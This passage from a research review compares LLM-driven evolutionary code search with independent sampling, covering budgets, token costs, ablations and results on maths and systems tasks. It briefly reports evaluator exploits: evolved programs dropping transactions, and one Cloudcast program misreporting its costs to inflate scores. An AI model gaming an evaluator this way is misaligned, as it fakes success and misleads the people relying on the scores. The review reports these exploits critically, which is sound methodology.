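The goal of the fourth case study was to order database transactions so that the whole batch would finish sooner. In the online version, the program had to be fast and couldn't know in advance which data each transaction would read or write. Starting from random ordering, OpenEvolve reached Shortest Makespan First, the best published method, but found nothing better. Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably seen the paper describing that method during training. On a similar task, some later searches raised their scores by leaving transactions out.

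In the offline version, the program was given every transaction's operations in advance and could take longer. The evolved algorithm shortened the schedule by 34% compared with Shortest Makespan First, which is designed for the stricter rules. For 500 transactions, Shortest Makespan First compares at most eight candidates at each step, or about 4,000 in all. The evolved algorithm tries moving each transaction to every position, scoring 250,000 complete schedules in a single pass. Some of the 34% must come from the looser rules and the extra computing, and the study includes no strong offline method for comparison.

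### Conflicting figures and failed searches

The gains in *Barbarians at the Gate* also differ from one part of the paper to another:

| Result | In the summary table | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Spot instances in several regions | 26% lower cost | 26%, roughly 30% and 48% |
| Expert placement | 2 times faster | 5 times faster |
| Reordering for database queries | 3.9 times faster | 3 times faster |
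| Offline transaction scheduling | 20% better | 34% better |

Some of these may refer to different baselines or runs, but the paper doesn't explain them. For expert placement, the running times of 19.6 and 3.7 milliseconds support the higher figure. The other gains are best read as approximate.

Not every search succeeded. One search for a way to compress a language model's weights reached about the same size as the existing method, but the compressed model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 14.2% worse. Another, on moving data between clouds, only matched the published cost. Cheng and colleagues also list common failures, based on a language model's reading of 420 records. Some searches kept producing similar programs. Others ended with a program that ignored a constraint, fitted only the workloads used in the search or exploited the evaluator. *AgentDiscover* (2026),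 a later comparison of search systems, had to correct the evaluator of a signal-processing task because it could be exploited, and excludes the scores from the original version.

Cheng and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what such systems can do, since the students had little time to tune them. This is a reasonable claim about the best achievable result. But the case studies don't report repeated runs, so a result may come from one lucky run, and another user can't assume they will do as well.

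### When one evaluation takes a day

The Berkeley searches were cheap partly because their simulators were fast. Hardware design is a harder test because its simulations can be slow. In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) designed prefetchers for a championship in which the full simulation of one design takes more than a day. A prefetcher is a circuit that predicts which data a processor will need and loads it early into a cache, a small and fast memory.

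DuoArchitect replaces the program database with a team of agents. One agent assigns work to the others and has them merge promising designs. The others write their own quick tests to decide which designs should get a longer test. In the main run, about 19,800 designs went through quick tests, 1,521 went on to a simulation lasting a few hours, and 22 received the full evaluation.

Kon and colleagues measured how often a quick test ranked two designs in the same order as the few-hour simulation. A trace is a recording of a program's memory use.

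| Traces in the quick test | Speed-up over the longer simulation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 times | 86% |
| 16–20 | 26 times | 77% |
| 7–15 | 65 times | 57% |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times | 50% |

The smallest tests were useless for ranking designs because guessing would also get 50% right. The longer simulation kept bad designs from winning but, as in any evaluation cascade, it couldn't recover good designs that an agent had already dropped.

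The final design executed 9.2% more instructions per clock cycle than the championship's baseline, compared with gains of 3.5% for the human winner's design and 3.9% for ArchAgent v2, an evolutionary system that builds on AlphaEvolve. The lead also held on the 479 single-processor traces in the full evaluation that the agents had never seen. All three designs ran in the same simulator, so this comparison is fairer than most. Nobody has yet shown the gain on a physical chip. The longer simulations alone took between 50,000 and 133,000 processor-core hours per run.

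Kon and colleagues also ran three separate coding agents with Claude Opus 5, the model used in an earlier run of DuoArchitect. At an equal 72,700 core-hours, that run had gained 6.4% on single-processor tests with full memory bandwidth, and the best separate agent had gained 5.8%. The difference is modest and based on one run of the full system. Because each separate agent could still build on its own earlier work, the difference measures the value of coordinating agents. Testing the database would require a control without access to earlier programs.

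### Human code as the baseline

Nearly all the other results compare an evolved program with code that people or compilers had already produced. This is the right comparison for an engineer deciding whether to install the program. Google's scheduler is useful if it recovers more capacity than the old one, however AlphaEvolve found it. But, as with the mathematical records, the comparison doesn't show what the database contributed. The white paper's test of AlphaEvolve without evolution covered two mathematical problems and no engineering ones. A radio-network study, described in a later section, is a rare exception because it included a matched control.

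In expert placement, a capable model might suggest replacing Python loops with operations on whole tables on its first attempt, since this is standard advice. It is harder to tell whether the model alone would have found the snake pattern. According to Cheng and colleagues, the pattern didn't help at first, and the large gain came when later programs used it in several stages of the algorithm. This suggests that stored programs helped, but the same model might also have written the complete version in one of 300 separate attempts.

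By the paper's upper limits, the eleven Berkeley searches cost no more than $132 in total. The control, which would give the same models the same number of calls without the stored programs, would probably have cost about as much or less, because the prompts would be shorter.

The winning programs came late in two runs, which is weak evidence that the model was building on stored programs. The single-region spot policy came at iteration 389 of 400, and the final query program came at iteration 97 of 100. If every attempt were independent, the best would be equally likely to come at any point in the run, and the chance of it coming that late or later would be 3% in the first run and 4% in the second. Later attempts in these runs were therefore probably better than earlier ones. However, the searches started from existing code, and early changes to it may have been worse than what the model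 would have written from a fresh prompt. Improvement within a run therefore can't show that the run ended with a better program than the same number of independent attempts would have produced.

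## How to compare the search with the same model unaided

A test of the frozen model without the stored programs can give it one attempt or thousands, and can start it from nothing or from the same program as the search. Each version measures something different, and the result also depends on whether the search and the unaided model use equal numbers of calls, tokens, dollars or hours.

### From one attempt to a minimal loop

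The table lists the possible controls from weakest to strongest, with the full search in the last row.

| Method | What the model sees in each call | What this adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | the task | |
| Independent sampling | the task | more draws, from which the evaluator picks the best |
| Repeated edits of the starting program | the task and the starting program | something to start from |
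| Minimal loop | the task and a few of the model's own earlier programs | building on earlier results |
| Full search | the task and programs chosen by the database | islands, grids and rules for choosing parents |

A search may beat a single attempt only because it samples the model more times, which independent sampling also does. If the search also beats independent sampling, the difference must come from luck or from what was in the prompts.

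During the search, the model sees a starting program. This saves it from writing everything again, but may also lead it towards a poor approach. Novikov and colleagues controlled for the starting program in their test of AlphaEvolve without evolution.

A minimal loop lets the model build on its own work. Gideoni and colleagues built one that starts by having the model write 20 programs. Each later call shows the model three programs and their scores. The three are picked at random, regardless of score, from the programs in the previous batch that ran successfully. After ten batches the loop starts over. It has three settings of its own, compared with tens for ShinkaEvolve. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) instead sample edits to the best verified solution so far. If the full search beats this greedy loop, keeping more than one program probably helped.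 If it beats only the random loop, the advantage may come from selecting by score.

The names of controls can mislead. *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) uses a greedy loop whose prompts depend on earlier results, but calls it "Best-of-N", a common name for independent sampling. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a control called Independent-K, which makes several separate calls with the same parent program and then updates the database. It tests whether asking for several programs in one answer works better than asking for them one at a time. The model still sees stored programs, so this control can't measure what those programs add.

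### What has to stay the same

The search and the unaided control need the same model, evaluator and search space. They also need the same prompt and starting program, except for whatever the control deliberately leaves out. The tests on circle packing and the uncertainty inequality showed that hints in the prompt or a wider search space can matter more than the search method.

The model's settings should also be the same with and without the search. In their $20 comparisons, Gideoni and colleagues limited every method to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per call. However, ShinkaEvolve divided its calls among three Gemini 2.5 models of different strengths, while the two simple methods used only the strongest, so some of the difference in results could come from the weaker models. Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted several of ShinkaEvolve's settings, because its defaults were not competitive with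 the simple methods and would have made the comparison unfair to the search.

The evaluator needs the same time limit and hardware for the search and the unaided model, since a program that calls a numerical solver completes more trials on a faster processor. If researchers inspect one side's winning program for exploits, they have to inspect the other's too.

### The chance that one of many attempts succeeds

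Suppose a single call reaches some target score with probability p. If every call uses the same prompt, the calls are independent, and all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Ellis and Castro derive this as the limiting case of a search whose prompts never depend on earlier results, so only more draws can improve the outcome. The value of p depends on both the model and the prompt, and the search stores programs to build prompts for which p is higher.

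Nobody knows p in advance, but a large pool of samples gives an estimate. If c of n sampled programs reach the target, a random selection of k of them includes at least one success with probability

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Gideoni and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem and used this formula to work out what smaller budgets would have achieved. If two of the 2,000 programs reach the target, for example, a budget of 1,000 samples succeeds 75% of the time.

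When no program in the pool reaches the target, the formula gives zero, but this shows only that p is small. If one call in 10,000 reaches a target, 82% of pools of 2,000 samples will contain no success.

### A target that needs two steps

Imagine a packing that requires two changes to the starting program. One call in 100 makes the first change. Once that change is in place, one call in 100 makes the second. A loop that stores the first change needs two successes, so over 200 calls it fails only if it has none or just one. Its chance of reaching the target is

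1 − 0.99^200 − 200 × 0.01 × 0.99^199 ≈ 60%.

An independent call has to make both changes at once. If the two chances multiply, this happens once in 10,000 calls, and the chance that 200 calls include a success is

1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 2%.

Including stored programs in the prompt makes it longer. If this doubles the cost of a call, a fair control gets 400 independent calls, but its chance of success is still 4%. It would need about 9,000 calls to match the loop's chance.

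The result reverses if one call in 100 can reach the target directly. The stored programs then add nothing, and their cost puts the loop behind:

| | Loop, 200 calls | Independent, 200 calls | Independent, 400 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target needs two separate steps | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| One call in 100 reaches the target | 87% | 87% | 98% |

The two methods are equal at a point between these extremes. If one call in 300 makes both changes at once, and the loop can also benefit from such a call, then 200 loop calls and 400 independent calls each succeed a little under three quarters of the time. If the model makes both changes at once more often than once in 300 calls, independent sampling is the better use of the money.

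The 60% also depends on the evaluator giving a higher score to a program with only the first change. Otherwise the loop does not favor that program. Ellis and Castro tested a task with this problem, in which a program had to find a path through every free cell of a grid, using a sequence of moves that reads the same forwards and backwards. The evaluator gave 0 to every invalid path, so a path through 90% of the cells scored no better than one through none. They made 286 runs with ten models or model combinations and three search methods, and all of the more than 120,000 programs scored 0, so independent sampling would have done at least as well.

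### More runs or longer runs

A search can use its budget for more runs or for longer ones. Let Mᵢ(t) be the best score run i has found after t iterations. After k runs of t iterations each, the search has proposed k × t programs, and its result is the largest of M₁(t), …, M_k(t).

If researchers have logged n runs, they can work out the expected best of k runs by averaging over every possible choice of k. With the n values of Mᵢ(t) sorted from lowest to highest as m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ … ≤ mₙ, the expected best is

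Σ mⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from j = k to n.

The fraction is the chance that mⱼ is the highest of the k values chosen.

Suppose strategy A scores 1, 2, 3 and 10 in four runs, and strategy B scores 5, 5, 5 and 6. With one run, A averages 4 and B averages 5.25. If we keep the better of two runs, A averages 6.33 and B averages 5.5. The best of all four runs is 10 for A and 6 for B. A strategy whose scores vary more gains more from extra runs, so the number of runs can determine which strategy looks better.

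Oved and colleagues looked for this effect in *Evolution or Illusion?*. They ran EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve on five tasks with the model gpt-5-mini, making forty runs of 200 iterations for each combination. That is 8,000 proposed programs per combination and 120,000 in total. Because they had logged every score, they could calculate the expected result for any smaller number of runs and iterations. (Runs of a single iteration would all edit the starting program, so one edge of this grid is itself one of the controls described above.)

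The ranking changed on several tasks. Two of them were Cloudcast, where the program plans cheap data transfers between clouds, and the Heilbronn problem, where it spreads points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Strategy | Expected score, one run | Best of forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (× 1,000) | EvoX | 1.19 (last) | 1.82 (first) |
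| | OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 (last) |
| | AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 |
| Heilbronn (× 100) | EvoX | 2.955 | 3.523 (first) |
| | OpenEvolve | 2.931 (last) | 3.388 (last) |
| | AdaEvolve | 3.039 (first) | 3.498 |

The reversal on Cloudcast is the more striking, but it may not be real, because the best result from forty runs depends on a single program. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) later examined what appear to be the same runs and found that EvoX's top Cloudcast program misreports its costs. The evaluator calculates the price from network data that the program submits, so false data can reduce the calculated price to a fraction of the true cost. Without that program, EvoX and AdaEvolve were almost level in the later comparison, which used a smaller budget. The Heilbronn evaluator checks each program's output properly,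 so that reversal stands, although EvoX's final lead is less than 1%.

The best way to divide the budget also varied. On PRISM, a task about scheduling language-model requests on servers, with a budget of about 800 programs, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 iterations. The choice hardly matters there, because going from one full run to forty raised EvoX's score only from 26.254 to 26.256 and OpenEvolve's from 26.240 to 26.256. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 iterations. Its top score comes from a program that leaves out most of the transactions, so the 40-iteration figure reflects how soon the exploit appears more than how long a useful search should run.

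Oved and colleagues also resampled the runs to see how often a smaller budget gives a different ranking from the full budget. Adding runs made the ranking steadily more reliable, while adding iterations did so only late. This is a good reason to report many runs. Averages alone are not enough. In a shape-packing task that Ellis and Castro studied, final scores clustered near 44 and 72, so an average of 58 would describe none of the runs. They also prove that a run's best score so far doesn't generally determine its chance of improving, because two runs with equal scores may have different programs to build on.

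### Calls, tokens, dollars and hours

Counting proposed programs treats them all as equally expensive. Oved and colleagues checked this against the logs of their 600 runs:

| Method | Tokens per program | Model calls per program |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 23,000 | 1.3 |
| EvoX | 27,000 | 1.8 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,900 | 1.5 |
| Independent sampling | 4,100–6,000 | 1 |

A search prompt includes the current program and others from the database, and these programs grow during the run. If both methods produce the same number of programs, the search therefore uses nearly six times as many tokens as independent sampling. Comparing them by number of calls accounts for retries but still ignores prompt length.

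They then compared each strategy with 8,000 independent samples per task, after removing programs that exploit the evaluator. Each ratio below is the search's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, so 1 means a tie.

| What both sides spend equally | Average ratio | Strategy–task pairs where the search leads by at most 5% or trails | OpenEvolve on Cloudcast |
|---|---|---|---|
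| Programs | 1.085 | 11 of 15 | 1.02 |
| Calls | 1.083 | 11 of 15 | 1.01 |
| Tokens | 1.069 | 12 of 15 | 0.99 |

When both methods use the same number of tokens, the three remaining pairs are all on the Heilbronn problem, where the search leads by 23% to 28%. OpenEvolve no longer leads on Cloudcast, but the uncertainty range of 0.97 to 1.12 is too wide to tell which method is better there.

Changing the unit removes about a fifth of the search's average advantage, which is less than the paper's argument would lead a reader to expect. Removing exploits had a much larger effect in one case, cutting AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling from 5.06 to 1.02. The extra samples did little because independent sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of the sample count added nothing on circle packing and 3.6% on Cloudcast, the largest gain on any task. In the two-step example,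 by contrast, six times as many calls would raise the chance of success from 2% to 11%.

An important difference can also look small as a percentage. EvoX and AdaEvolve lead independent sampling by 4% on circle packing, which is roughly 0.1 in a sum of radii near 2.6. AlphaEvolve improved the old record by less than 0.002, so independent sampling stopped far below the record. Counting how often each method reached a target score would have made this clearer.

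The token comparison has biases in both directions. It covers only about a fifth of the search logs because the samples ran out, and the search was still improving at that point. But the calculation also uses the best number of runs for each search strategy, which a user can't know in advance. The size of the lead also depends on the model. With gemini-2.5-flash, the ratio at equal tokens averaged 1.30 across three of the tasks.

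Oved and colleagues count tokens rather than dollars because prices change, and they suggest multiplying the counts by the current price. This requires counting input and output tokens separately, since providers usually charge more for output. The stored programs in a search prompt add input tokens. Suppose a search call uses 24,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, while an independent call uses 2,000 and 3,000. If an output token costs eight times as much as an input token, the search call uses 5.4 times as many tokens but costs only 1.8 times as much. In the $20 comparisons by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve cost slightly less per program than the simple methods, perhaps because it sent some calls to cheaper models.

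Yang and colleagues found a ranking that depends on which tokens count. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, the search system PartEvo beat another called LoongFlow by 0.350 to 0.374 with equal input tokens, but lost by 0.385 to 0.374 with equal output tokens. PartEvo's results varied so much between runs that this reversal could be due to chance. The differences in what equal spending buys are much clearer. These are their averages for packing 26 circles with Gemini 3 Flash:

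| | TurboEvolve | PartEvo | OpenEvolve | LoongFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of model calls | $1.96 | $1.96 | $1.95 | $1.86 |
| Programs evaluated | 797 | 234 | 107 | 73 |
| Evaluator time, hours | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| Elapsed time, hours | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

TurboEvolve gets several programs from each answer, so it evaluated seven times as many as OpenEvolve for the same money. OpenEvolve finished in about half the time, so it could have kept running if the two had been given equal time instead of equal money.

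When token use is equal, a search may lead only because each of its programs takes fewer tokens, which lets it test more of them. Yang and colleagues checked this by comparing TurboEvolve with Independent-K on the uncertainty inequality. With equal tokens, TurboEvolve evaluated 800 programs and Independent-K only about 170 to 200. When each method evaluated almost 800 programs, TurboEvolve still had the better average, 0.331 against 0.347 (lower is better), so on this task its lead did not come only from testing more programs.

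Comparing by elapsed time favours independent sampling, because all its calls can run at once, while a search must wait for earlier results. Gideoni and colleagues report that their two simple methods took between one and three hours per mathematical problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. When evaluation is the main expense, the number of evaluations is a more useful budget. Testing one of the small harnesses for the AIME questions typically costs between $1 and $10, far more than writing it. For that task, Gideoni and colleagues gave repeated sampling a budget of 50 evaluated harnesses and ShinkaEvolve about 60.

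## The search against independent samples

The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve teams each tested their system without its stored programs and got worse results. Outside researchers have since run similar tests. In some, the search did much better than independent sampling from the same model, and in others it did about as well.

### FunSearch with parts removed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran this test on the admissible set I(15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors when full. They removed one component of FunSearch at a time and ran each version five times, generating up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

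| Version | What changed | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | nothing | 2 of 5 |
| One parent | each prompt shows one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | all programs share one population, still grouped into clusters | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | every prompt is the user's original one | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | the model writes code that puts all the candidate vectors in order, instead of a function that scores one vector | 0 of 5 |

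The version without evolution is independent sampling. Its five failures alone are weak evidence, because a method that succeeds 40% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. The average size of the largest set is better evidence because it uses all the runs, including those that fell short. The full system had the highest average, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude that evolution and the skeleton matter most. Because a person writes the skeleton, their conclusion also supports the view that how a task is formulated affects the result as much as the search does.

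The other two changes did less harm. With one island, the search still found large sets. With one parent, it succeeded in one of five runs instead of two. That is no real difference with so few runs, but this version also did worse on the 512-vector cap set.

All versions generated the same number of programs but not the same number of tokens. This difference matters less here than in other comparisons because a FunSearch prompt contains only two short functions.

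Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried keeping the database and replacing the language model with random edits. They wrote a list of permitted operations, such as adding a variable or swapping one arithmetic operation for another, and tuned it with FunSearch's best programs in mind. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run got within 240 vectors of the full set. On this task, the model and the database did better together than either did alone.

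### AlphaEvolve with parts removed

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with and without evolution on two tasks, finding faster ways to multiply matrices and finding large kissing arrangements. Without evolution, every prompt contains the same initial program, so the model can try to improve that program as often as the budget allows but can never build on its own improvements.

On both tasks, they also tried leaving the background information out of the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they tested three more versions: one that didn't evolve the prompts, one that used only a small model, and one that let the model change only the loss function (the formula the optimization algorithm minimizes) instead of the whole file.

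Novikov and colleagues plot the average score against the share of the compute budget used, with three runs per version. The full system scored highest on both tasks, and they conclude that every component they removed makes a significant contribution. However, the scores combine several targets on a scale with no unit, so the curves don't show whether AlphaEvolve would still have found the 48-multiplication algorithm or the 593 spheres without evolution.

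For the kissing numbers, Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the version without evolution could still start each program from the best construction found so far, as AlphaEvolve's search mode does. If it could not, the curve shows the combined effect of losing both the earlier programs and the earlier constructions.

The matrix result is easier to understand, because a model that always starts from the same initial program would have to fit into one answer all the changes that AlphaEvolve could spread over 15 steps.

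### A small loop against 100,000 attempts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, gave independent sampling a far larger budget than the search. Their four tasks were I(15, 10), two problems of packing items into bins as they arrive, and planning a short round trip through many locations. Their search is a minimal loop that shows the model the best program so far and replaces that program whenever a new one scores higher.

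With GPT-3.5, the loop came closer on average to the best known results in 500 calls than independent sampling did in up to 100,000. The plots compare the loop with a top group of the independent samples, which is somewhat unfair to sampling because a user would keep only the best one. But the best sample barely improved as the budget grew, so the unfairness is unlikely to change the conclusion.

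Better models didn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues gave nine models 10,000 independent attempts each. For eight of them, including GPT-4 and a model with 7 billion parameters, the best program fell an average of 4.2% to 4.6% short of the best known results. The ninth, a much smaller and older model, fell 9.2% short. All nine are now several generations old, so this is mainly evidence about how much the search helped in 2024.

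### Sharing out a radio network

A mobile operator can divide a base station's capacity among several services, called slices, and promise each one a minimum data rate. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) evolved Python programs that adjust this division as reception changes. In their main simulation, the four slices with promised rates would need 80 points of capacity even with perfect reception, but only 70 are available. The program therefore has to choose which promises to keep, using reception readings that are always one step out of date.

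The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and each run had a budget of 64 programs. Prompting alone meant asking for 64 programs with the same task description and keeping the best. Evolution from scratch began with 16 such programs, then ran 12 rounds of four edits. Each edit started from one of the four best programs, and the prompt included that program's code, its score and a summary of its behavior. For both methods, the researchers chose the winner using 16 simulated reception records and then tested it on 200 new ones.

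They ran each method ten times, and also started the evolution from five existing programs:

| Method | Score of the starting program | Average score on new records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | | 0.327 |
| Evolution from a fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 0.529 |
| Evolution from a short greedy program | 0.204 | 0.608 |
| Evolution from a prompted program | 0.297 | 0.436 |
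| Evolution from an expert's rule | 0.541 | 0.677 |
| Evolution from an earlier evolved program | 0.678 | 0.712 |
| The expert's rule, unchanged | | 0.613 |

(The starting scores are for the worst of the 16 records, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages.)

Evolution from scratch scored about twice as high as prompting alone. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.160 and 0.192, so the difference of 0.169 is only about 2.1 times its standard error. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Both methods scored far below the expert's rule.

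The comparison matches the number of programs but not the number of tokens, and the prompts for edits are longer. More samples might not have closed the gap, though, because prompting alone improved little after its first few programs. A bigger complication is that the edits came with a summary of the parent program's behaviour, so some of the gain may come from this feedback rather than from the stored code.

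The higher scores further down the table can't be compared with prompting alone, because the search was given the fixed-threshold rule and independent sampling was not. The rule performs badly, but its code contains the formula that converts signal quality into data rate, which the task description leaves out. One evolved program that had to guess this formula overestimated the best possible rate by a factor of five. After the researchers corrected a single number in it by hand, its score on the worst record rose from 0.323 to 0.726. To separate the effect of the formula from that of the search, they would have had to include the rule in the prompt for independent sampling too.

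They also ran a simpler version with one guaranteed slice. When that slice's reception collapses, the best response is to give up its promised rate and release its capacity to other traffic. The best fixed division scored 0.930. The best of 144 programs written independently by two families of models scored 0.905, and an evolved program scored 0.940. Depending on the prompt's wording, either 3 or 13 of the first 20 programs had a rule for releasing capacity, but no wording produced a threshold in the right place, whereas evolution found one that worked.

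This looks like a real case of a target that needs two steps, since the model often wrote the rule immediately and the threshold came later. However, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari matched the budgets only in the four-slice experiment. Conventional reinforcement learning also outperformed the evolved program here, averaging 0.953 over five training runs.

### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues made the broadest comparison on problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. They chose nine of the problems and compared ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and their own minimal loop, which picks earlier programs at random. Each method had $20 per problem, Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt, which contained very few hints. For ShinkaEvolve, $20 paid for 500 to 800 programs.

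Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the minimal loop did so on six. Seven of the problems show most of the pattern:

| Problem | Better | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Minimal loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
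| Flatness of f∗f | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Peak of f∗f | lower | 1.510 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points in a triangle | higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| 26 circles | higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five of the nine problems, lost on two and tied on two. Independent sampling had the worst average rank, 2.3, compared with 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve and 1.8 for the minimal loop. According to the figures that Gideoni and colleagues list, ShinkaEvolve and the minimal loop each beat four of the nine records that stood before AlphaEvolve, while independent sampling beat two.

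The kissing number is the clearest reason not to treat the cheap methods as substitutes for AlphaEvolve. In 11 dimensions, their best arrangement has 438 spheres, 26% fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. A classical regular packing also has 438 spheres around each one, so the model may have recalled it. The cheap methods also failed to reach the older records for sums and differences and for the peak of f∗f. Nobody outside Google knows how much it spent running AlphaEvolve on these problems, and Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a higher budget and more expert knowledge. The table therefore can't show how much of AlphaEvolve's lead comes from a better search.

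Another weakness is that ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 for each problem. Without hints, ShinkaEvolve found the 2.63598 packing in only one of three runs, so a different run could have changed that row. The count of four out of nine could easily have been three or five.

ShinkaEvolve is also only one of several open systems. Gideoni and colleagues tried OpenEvolve too, but it often crashed with Gemini models, so they ran it with OpenAI models for 300 generations. On the six problems it completed, it ranked below the other methods on average. This result is hard to interpret because the models differed.

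### Programming and machine-learning contests

Gideoni and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten programming-contest problems where the goal is a good heuristic for a hard optimization task. Each method generated 50 programs per problem. Independent sampling and the minimal loop each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. The researchers suggest that, with only 50 programs, ShinkaEvolve may waste some on partial edits, or that working on one program after another may commit it to a poor approach early.

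Independent sampling did much worse on ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The search system was AIDE, which was built for this kind of work, and each method had 24 hours per competition. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two competitions, while the minimal loop did so in six. First attempts almost never ran without errors, so both simple methods let the model debug each program until it worked. This gave independent sampling some feedback, but never from its other programs.

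Comparing the two simple methods with each other is a better test of whether stored programs help, because they use the same model and nearly the same prompt, without ShinkaEvolve's other features to complicate the result. The minimal loop beat independent sampling on four mathematical problems, tied on three and lost on two. In the Kaggle competitions, it won seven times and lost three times. If the two methods were equally good, the loop would still win at least 11 of the 16 contests without a tie about one time in ten. The results suggest that earlier programs help, even when the loop picks them without looking at their scores, but the evidence is not strong.

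### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Search | Model | Programs per run | Starting program in the control's prompt | Result against independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch on I(15, 10) | Codey | up to 2.5 million | yes | ahead |
| AlphaEvolve on two tasks | Gemini 2.0 | not stated | yes | ahead on both |
| Minimal loop on four tasks | GPT-3.5 | 500, against up to 100,000 samples | yes | ahead on average |
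| Evolution from scratch, radio network | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | no | ahead |
| ShinkaEvolve on nine problems | Gemini 2.5 | 500–800 | no | 5 wins, 2 ties, 2 losses |
| Three open strategies on five tasks | gpt-5-mini | 200, with up to 40 runs combined | no | ahead by more than 5% in 3 of 15 cases |

The last row is Oved and colleagues' comparison at equal token cost, in which all three large leads were on the Heilbronn problem.

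The size of the budget doesn't explain why independent sampling wins some comparisons and loses others. It lost with 64, 100,000 and 2.5 million programs, but with 50 it beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten programming-contest problems. Oved and colleagues also found that its scores tend to level off as the sample grows.

A larger budget may still help the search, because it can keep building on its earlier work. The larger budget is one possible reason AlphaEvolve did so much better than the $20 methods on the kissing number. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets. They point to a study of mathematical proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment. But that system also evolved its programs, so the study is evidence for simple evolutionary loops and not for independent sampling.

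The strength of the model explains more. On the 26 circles, gpt-5-mini's best independent sample scored roughly 2.53, and Oved and colleagues got 2.636 from the best of forty EvoX runs with the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.632 without any stored programs. A search can add about 0.1 to the weaker model's result on this task but only about 0.004 to the stronger one's. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts. Model strength can't be the whole explanation either, because with gpt-5-mini the search led by a wide margin on the Heilbronn problem but by very little on the other four tasks.

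The starting program is another possible cause. In the first three studies in the table, independent sampling always began from a given program, and it did worse than evolution in all three. If that program was poor, including it in thousands of prompts may have kept the model's output close to a bad approach. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was given no starting program in the radio study and still did worse without evolution, so this can't be the only cause. None of these studies ran independent sampling both with and without a starting program, which would have measured the effect directly.

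Stored programs might also help simply by giving the model working code to copy. Results from Oved and colleagues, who repeated their two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, allow a rough check. About 75% of the model's independent attempts were valid on circle packing, but only 20% were on the Heilbronn problem, where the search led by 17% to 26% at equal token cost. Having only a fifth of the attempts valid is like halving the sample a little over twice. With gpt-5-mini, the last doubling of the sample on this problem raised the best score by only 1.4%. If Haiku's scores level off in the same way, its invalid programs would account for a lead of about 3%, far less than the observed lead.

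The explanation that best fits the results is that search has an advantage over independent samples when a problem needs several steps. Oved and colleagues give this explanation for the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program keeps producing gains, while on their other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. It also fits AlphaEvolve's 15 successive changes for matrix multiplication and the radio program that needed a rule and then a threshold. The uncertainty inequality requires only three numbers, and every method found the same answer.

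The kissing number problem fits this pattern less well. Gideoni and colleagues expected a loop to beat independent sampling on it, because models tend to write out an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one. But the minimal loop only tied with independent sampling, and ShinkaEvolve did worse than both. The minimal loop starts over every ten batches, so it may never have had time for a long series of improvements. This doesn't explain ShinkaEvolve's result, because ShinkaEvolve kept its programs for the whole run.

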